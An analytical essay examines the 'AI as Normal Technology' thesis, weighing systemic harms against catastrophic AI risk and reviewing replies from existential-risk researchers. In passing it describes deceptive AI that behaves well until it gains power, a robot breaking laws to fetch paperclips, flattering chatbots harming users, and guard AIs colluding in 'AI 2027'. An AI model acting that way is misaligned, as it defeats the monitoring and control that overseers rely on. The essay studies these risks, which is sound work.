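# AI as Normal Technology: The Case That Systemic Harms Matter More Than Catastrophic Risk

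## What does "AI as Normal Technology" claim?

"AI as Normal Technology" is a long essay about how and how fast artificial intelligence will change society, and which of its dangers deserve the most attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published it in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy while people and institutions stayed in charge of them. They expect the same of AI over decades.

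Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against the view that AI is on its way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The best-known statement of this view is "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others, published two weeks before the essay. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Anyone who expects that will care most about whether humans can keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the timing was a coincidence, but commentators have compared the two ever since.

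"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" in three senses. It describes today's AI as a tool. It predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, even when it is far more advanced. And it prescribes treating AI as something people can and should control, which it says requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A reader could easily accept the description but doubt the prediction. The prediction also depends partly on the prescription, since Narayanan and Kapoor think human choices could still produce very different futures, including the one in "AI 2027". This makes their view harder to test than a plain forecast, because if people handed over control and disaster followed, the prediction would be wrong but the advice to keep control would look better.

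The essay has four parts, on the speed of progress, the division of work between people and advanced AI, the risks, and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor present it as a worldview and as what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully planned for computers.

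### From invention to diffusion

The economic argument starts by separating three processes that people tend to lump together as "AI progress", each of which faces obstacles that slow it down. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Diffusion is people and organisations adopting the products and adapting to them.

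Narayanan and Kapoor say invention is slowed by a shortage of computing power and by researchers' habit of herding around popular ideas, as when the field sidelined neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these obstacles. They intend their argument to hold even if invention speeds up without limit, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use.

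"AI as Normal Technology" argues that innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives improved the software further. That process took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Organisations also rely on much knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm. The paper therefore treats exam scores as a poor guide to economic impact. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised law, and the most important parts of legal work are the hardest to grade.

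Diffusion is slowest of all, and in high-stakes settings it is slow for good reason. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Organisations that make decisions about people's lives have mostly stayed with older tools. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old types of statistical model. Diffusion takes time in lower-stakes settings too, because people have to change their habits and firms have to change their procedures.

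The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with gears and belts carrying its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam power but kept everything else, and gained little. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, report that the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners used electricity to deliver power wherever it was needed. They had to learn by experiment to reorganize factories around the production line, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently.

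In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) compared those first factory owners to companies that now hope to buy AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers. He also split diffusion into early adoption, when people try the products, and adaptation, when they reorganise work around them. He said adaptation takes decades and has not really started even among software engineers, who took up AI early.

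Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Electrification shows that a technology can be in wide use for decades before it brings large gains. It is weaker evidence that AI must take as long, because AI might help people redesign their work around it, which a dynamo could not do for factories.

As evidence of current AI use, the essay cites a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their finding that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in August 2024 made headlines. But most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive. The economists also compared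 AI with the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the PC had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing, and that counting users ignores how many hours they spend using it. They say AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC on some measures.

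"AI as Normal Technology" is right that hours of use measure adoption better than the number of users. But the figures date from less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and the dispute is about the rate of change. We would expect a low share of work hours that early whether diffusion was slow or fast.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about safety by arguing that "intelligence" is the wrong thing to worry about, because nobody can define it well enough to rank species and machines on one scale. They focus instead on capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge have given them the power to alter the climate, which their ancestors lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think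 the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them.

"AI as Normal Technology" claims that few real-world tasks are likely to resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine's performance. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

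In the feared route to catastrophe, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means building AI so that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power.

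An AI system with the skills to make a bank transfer still needs permission to make one. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. To this, Narayanan and Kapoor add monitoring, automatic cut-offs when a system crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse what an AI has done. Other limits come from the time it takes to test things in the real world. New medical treatments have to go through clinical trials, and Narayanan pointed out in his keynote that these often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people. Computation in a laboratory cannot replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. They therefore spend little time on recursive self-improvement, the prospect that each generation of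 AI will speed up work on the next.

Some of these outside limits are much firmer than others. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external", which is partly a description and partly a recommendation. Clinical trials take years whether or not an AI company is careful, but access controls work only while nobody loosens them, and a firm racing its competitors may loosen them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation should require whatever control the market doesn't. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind "AI 2027", lists six theses that the team rejects, including the idea that control can suffice without alignment.

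### The ranking and its condition

After discussing accidents, arms races, misuse and misaligned AI, Narayanan and Kapoor turn to systemic risks, which are large-scale social harms that go beyond the effects of any one AI system, such as rising inequality and concentrated power. Their most disputed claim is that if AI is normal technology, "these risks become far more important" than the catastrophic ones. The claim is conditional, and quoting only the second half changes its meaning. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is normal technology can accept the claim and still have to decide how much weight to give the other 20%.

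Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis in September 2025. They argue that a long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the length of the chain gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim", one that many readers find almost tautological. It is easy to accept, but it does not by itself show that systemic harms matter more than catastrophic risk, because governments could have many chances to prevent a catastrophe and miss all of them.

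According to the same guide, the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, which matters for the ranking because a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better AI will not eliminate the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so is not especially hard.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's effects on the labour market had so far been those of a normal technology, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt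 the technology. The comparison with factory electrification may therefore be persuasive about jobs and wages, but it is no reason to worry less about a criminal with a capable model. Ranking systemic harms above catastrophic ones requires a safety argument that holds independently of the economic one.

One common misreading of "normal" is that the essay expects AI to stop improving. Interest in it surged in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Neither weak models nor breakthroughs and benchmark records can therefore settle whether they are right, and the evidence has to come from workplaces, institutions and actual harms. Narayanan does allow one exception. He said in his 2026 keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity,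 for instance through recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, contrary to the other misreading of their view. Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the 2025 guide places the pair's expectations for labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they doubted that it would convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

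### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Many critics of the focus on extinction also claim that it draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Narayanan was an early critic of that focus. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. The 2025 essay ranks risks by how much they matter if AI is normal, so its ranking does not depend on how much attention each risk receives.

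Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

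Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The headlines about existential risk did raise belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis, though, is about what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

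| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance. Only the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact looks like distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that study rated immediate harms above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

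This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It cannot rule out a slower kind of distraction, in which legislators, funders and editors spend years on one set of problems and neglect another. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined policy, funding and public interest and concluded that this distraction probably hadn't happened.

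## Why would systemic harms matter more than catastrophe?

Whether or not talk of extinction distracts anyone, the ranking needs an argument of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor never set theirs out step by step, but the discussion of risk in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay comes to roughly this:

1. AI does harm when people deploy it, so that is usually the best place to prevent harm.
2. Companies, regulators and security engineers have familiar ways to keep accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment from becoming catastrophes, and these will work for AI too.
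3. Systemic harms need no malfunction and no attacker. They come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.
4. The defences against catastrophe therefore do little about systemic harms, which earlier transformative technologies also brought.
5. So if AI is normal technology, systemic harms matter more than catastrophic ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't state the fourth step, but ranking systemic harms above catastrophe depends on it. Without it, good safety engineering would deal with both kinds of harm at once. Most of the disagreement is over the claim that familiar defences will be enough.

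### Four routes to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that build and deploy AI the main responsibility for guarding against accidents. They expect market incentives to be enough in many cases, and want safety regulation where they aren't. They admit that this could fail if one company became too big. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and its maker going out of business later would not make up for the damage. They answer that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accidents. But that makes concentrated power a cause of catastrophe as well as a systemic harm, so the two categories being ranked overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, allows for the same kind of overlap.

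The essay defines an arms race as a contest in which companies or governments deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight, so that careful competitors lose to reckless ones. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners ran similar races in the 19th century because other people bore the consequences of poor safety. Such races end once regulation makes the companies bear those consequences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show this happening with AI. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote the essay. They believe the companies' safety records helped cause their commercial results.

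Four companies are a small sample, and cars are a favourable case because it is fairly easy to tell which product was at fault when a car hits someone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, and TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on them more heavily. Regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that the algorithms caused the harm. Some uses of AI will be like cars and others like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, since a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, as with nuclear power. But they leave out military AI, including autonomous weapons, so their ranking of systemic harms above catastrophe covers only civilian risks.

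Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because harmful requests often look the same to the model as harmless ones. A phisher might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, pick out the ones who reveal a lot about themselves, and write each of them a persuasive email, but a marketing department does much the same. The better defences come later in the attack: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen purchases of dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. This argument is persuasive for phishing, where defenders can learn from each failure. But the first failure to stop an engineered pandemic might kill millions,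 so screening has to work nearly every time.

That leaves misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In the classic thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system the chance to do this. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might avoid this check by behaving well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect deception.

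Careful organisations make a technology prove itself before they rely on it. Others are less careful, and tests can mislead even the careful ones, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on critical infrastructure in the United States, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that adoption of AI there is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. That doesn't make an AI takeover likely, but few settings are more consequential than infrastructure, so the warning counts against the assumption that AI systems will have to prove themselves first.

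### Harm without malfunction

Narayanan and Kapoor list many systemic harms: entrenched bias and discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, growing inequality, concentrated power, weaker social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. When an employer uses AI to drive down wages, or a government uses it to watch dissidents, the AI is doing what its user wants, so testing it more thoroughly won't help. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, compares such risks to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused.

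The essay's main precedent is the Industrial Revolution. Although the machines worked, people crowded into cities and laboured in harsh conditions, and inequality grew. The upheaval helped produce both industrial capitalism and the socialist movements that opposed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor spend little time on how each harm would come about, but Bales (2025) gives more detail in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. AI could lower the wages of low-paid workers by taking over their tasks, or raise the wages of highly paid workers by making them more productive. It could also shift income from wages to capital, and a small part of the population owns most capital. The effect on employment is less clear, because automation reduces the demand for workers while higher productivity and new kinds of work increase it, as when computers created a need for IT support. Even if these effects eventually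 balance out, people need time to learn the new jobs, and unemployment can rise or wages fall in the meantime.

Trust suffers because language models can produce disinformation cheaply, tailor it to particular people, and write about as persuasively as humans do. People may come to believe false things, or stop believing reliable sources. Predictions based on this mechanism have done poorly so far. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their 2025 guide that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not materialised, whereas the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers.

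Power could concentrate because few organisations can build the best models. Most of these models come from a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and those who control them can use the gains to extend their lead. Bales adds that surveillance and automated armies could give autocrats more power than any ruler has ever had.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

The ranking matters for policy because some defences against one kind of risk make the other worse. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes sense if superintelligence is coming, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. But if AI is normal technology, nonproliferation gives those companies still more power,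 and a flaw in one model affects every product that relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the worms that spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation, because the technical knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the harm they do. Most of their resilience policies should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The exceptions are open models, more competition and having several regulators instead of one, which would spread AI and control over it more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these might make a superintelligence harder to control.

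A government can therefore adopt most of the resilience programme without taking a view on the ranking. But the choice between spreading powerful AI and restricting it does depend on the ranking. Here Narayanan and Kapoor seem to break their own rule that policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They acknowledge that open models fail this test. They recommend pursuing measures that fail it cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

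The dispute became more concrete in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could strengthen a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from protecting vulnerable computer systems. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, a commentary, predicted that hostile actors would match Mythos within a year or two whatever regulators did. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that governments had so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify rules for AI companies than for society at large. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience "the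 most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse and misalignment can be managed largely through defences outside the model, but they also say governments have neglected those defences. Until someone builds them, catastrophic risk is higher than their argument implies, which weakens the case for ranking systemic harms above it.

### Likelier, but not worse

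The essay makes a good case that systemic harms are likely. It doesn't show that they are worse than a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor introduce them as risks below the catastrophic level. If they are less severe, they can matter more only if catastrophe is much less probable or much harder to address. That depends on whether the familiar defences will hold.

Slow diffusion also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case on unemployment much more than their case on power. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, workers have decades to retrain or retire, and their children can choose other careers. The reasons to expect no sudden transformation are therefore also reasons to worry less about mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the Industrial Revolution took decades too and was miserable for many who lived through it. Change that is slow across an economy can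 also be fast within one trade, and they report that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses by April 2025. A gradual concentration of power is no less damaging than a quick one, since it may be harder to notice.

### Can systemic harms become existential?

Some researchers argue that systemic harms can be as severe as sudden catastrophes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

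Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. Her reply explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

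Narayanan and Kapoor write that their shift in focus roughly matches hers. They object that her scenario still relies heavily on attackers, while their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They consider the resulting harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The essay gives no real argument for "unlikely", and other researchers had already described a route to existential catastrophe that needs no attackers.

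*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their populations and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders to turn on their fellow citizens.

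If AI did most work more cheaply than humans, people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers. Governments would live off taxes on AI profits and have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenues and can be less responsive to their populations. Automated police and armies would then weaken the last check on a government, the possibility that people rise up or refuse to obey. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't. The winners would use their wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might have restrained them. People might stay prosperous for a while as their influence shrank. At the extreme, they could struggle to afford necessities because AI systems had outcompeted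 them for land and energy.

The oil comparison supports only part of this. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they show what happens when one kind of dependence weakens, but nobody has seen a state that needs hardly anyone. The main question is whether AI will replace human labour almost entirely, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't. They expect people to move to tasks that machines haven't taken over, increasingly specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also expect costly errors to deter companies from giving AI too much control. If they are right, institutions will keep needing people and gradual disempowerment can't get very far. But they don't forecast beyond the world they describe, so their answer covers the next few decades at best.

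Bales reaches a similar worry from assumptions much closer to theirs. He supposes that people and their institutions still run the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI resembles the paperclip maximiser. Even then, AI's harms could reduce society's ability to deal with them. Inequality can lead to unrest, repeated crises exhaust governments, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Meanwhile, the rich can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to act. Bales thinks this could end in an extreme and lasting concentration of power, or in people handing most important decisions to AI. He claims only that the possibility deserves study, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, so we can learn little from his paper about how likely any of this is. But his argument makes it hard to dismiss slow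 catastrophe just because AI is normal technology.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real people organise and resist. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the slide and stop it. They answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so resistance in one area meets pressure from the others. Still, they say much more about why resistance would fail than about how it might succeed. Jedlička doesn't find resistance entirely reassuring either, because he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict.

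If catastrophe can be slow as well as sudden, governments need some protection against both. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of regulators who watch for harms that build up across sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work where one side's remedy adds to the other side's risk. The conflict is over central oversight, since regulators who share information about mounting harms don't obviously create that problem, and the essay also calls for better monitoring.

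### Does the word "normal" excuse the harms?

Some people who don't fear superintelligence still dislike the essay's title. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal presents it as part of inevitable progress and distracts from the corporate and military interests that shape technology. She takes "normal" to mean "mainstream and mundane", but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject that reading, and they are as opposed as she is to the idea that technology determines its own course.

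Her point about power is harder to answer. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar more sympathetic to the essay, makes the same point in his June 2026 review for Jotwell. He likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is unlike any earlier technology. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to how AI will strengthen people who already have too much power. He considers it a mild remedy to fund research, build early-warning systems and promote competition when a small number of investors stand to profit from the harm.

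## Why do existential-risk researchers reject the argument?

Unlike Ohm and Watters, who worry about the people who control AI, existential-risk researchers worry that eventually nobody will control it. The most detailed reply from their side is the AI Futures Project's "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027". The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become far more capable than anything Narayanan and Kapoor consider. Several of the team's other objections depend on this prediction.

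In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply mostly "talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point. They did answer parts of it, though, and they had anticipated others in their original essay.

### Who sets the pace?

Much of the essay's evidence for slow diffusion comes from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project objects that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. After the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The team also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Doctors can open a chatbot without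 waiting for their hospital to approve, buy and install it, as they must with a sepsis tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys count users without recording what they use AI for. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this use is sensible because even unreliable AI can catch errors. The 76% and 12% figures must measure different things, and the narrower one is more useful for judging risk. Both are too old to be good evidence of current adoption.

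The team's better objection, which doesn't depend on doctors, is that AI labs, governments and militaries matter most. Labs face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the usual barriers to diffusion hardly apply to them. If one lab automated its research, it wouldn't matter much how long factories took to catch up. Factory electrification is evidence about a whole economy, but weak evidence about a single company that builds the technology and uses it first.

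The AI Futures Project credits Narayanan and Kapoor with admitting that their essay leaves out military AI, but argues that nobody can dismiss arms races without considering military AI. Armed forces rely on models from civilian companies, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. A government might therefore refuse, for military reasons, to restrain those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address this point in their guide.

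### Self-improvement and its bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that progress can be very fast without one.

The two sides also disagree about what makes learning slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades. The team replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the obstacle must be how much data the software needs, and future AI may need less. This is a fair point, although a teenager already has sixteen years' experience of moving around the world. The reply is less persuasive about medicine. An AI that learned more from each clinical trial might need fewer trials, but it would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

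Because of such delays, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence. They also think AI researchers are nowhere close to self-improvement. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens. By July 2026 Narayanan was giving the subject more attention, devoting to it one of the three arguments in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he made his "unless and until" exception. He said people should take self-improvement seriously, but that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but this doesn't answer the worry about control, since a lab could build a dangerous system while most people's jobs stayed the same.

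In *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI said humans were still central to the work.

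Both camps can find support in such numbers. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and if AI did 99%, a hundred times. The last few tasks therefore hold back the whole process until AI can do them too. OpenAI's 46% is a share of certain tasks, so nobody can use it directly in this calculation, but it is far below the level at which the gains become enormous. However, it doubled in about seven months.

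Computing power could remain a bottleneck even if AI did all the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible constraints on OpenAI's progress. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, isn't relying on these constraints. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

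### Super-sized machines

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project answers with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, even though everyone knows that a jumbo jet is. They argue that size is hard to define. A snake might be much longer than a person but only six inches wide. If size means weight, a hot-air balloon seems to have less than none. A person standing on a train is, in a way, larger than the train.

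The parody is a good answer to the claim that "superintelligence" means nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that people with AI tools will keep pace. Someone standing on a train adds little to its size, but someone working with an AI might improve its work a lot, for instance by noticing that the AI has misunderstood the problem. In chess, people add almost nothing, so whether they will keep pace depends on how many important tasks are like chess.

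Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few tasks at which AI could far outperform people, partly because many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that events are partly random and even the cleverest forecaster can't predict them perfectly. They believe trained forecasters are already close to this limit on geopolitical questions. One team of existential-risk researchers questions why the limit would be at current human performance. In 1980 people might have placed it at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who did much better, and teams with better statistical tools have since improved on them.

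Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought human performance was fixed and expect it to rise with better data and tools, including AI. They claim only that vast amounts of computation don't help with forecasting the way they do with chess. Contests between human and AI forecasters can test this. But if the human team can always use the newest AI, the prediction becomes hard to disprove, and a human victory may not mean much if the team is mostly copying the AI's answers.

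### Can people control AI they don't trust?

People who rely on AI to keep pace also need that AI to act in their interests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor look for options between leaving safety to the AI and having a person approve everything it does. They suggest limited access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and that companies audit systems before deploying them and use simpler, more reliable AI to oversee more capable AI.

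The AI Futures Project also wants control, but mainly because it could give researchers time to solve alignment while AI is roughly as capable as people. The team doubts that controls will hold against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security depends on defenders knowing which programs they can trust and on attackers having limited resources. Spy agencies can't rely on either, so they check the loyalty of their own staff as well as securing their computers. Using AI for defence doesn't help if the defender's AI is misaligned too. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", the American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.
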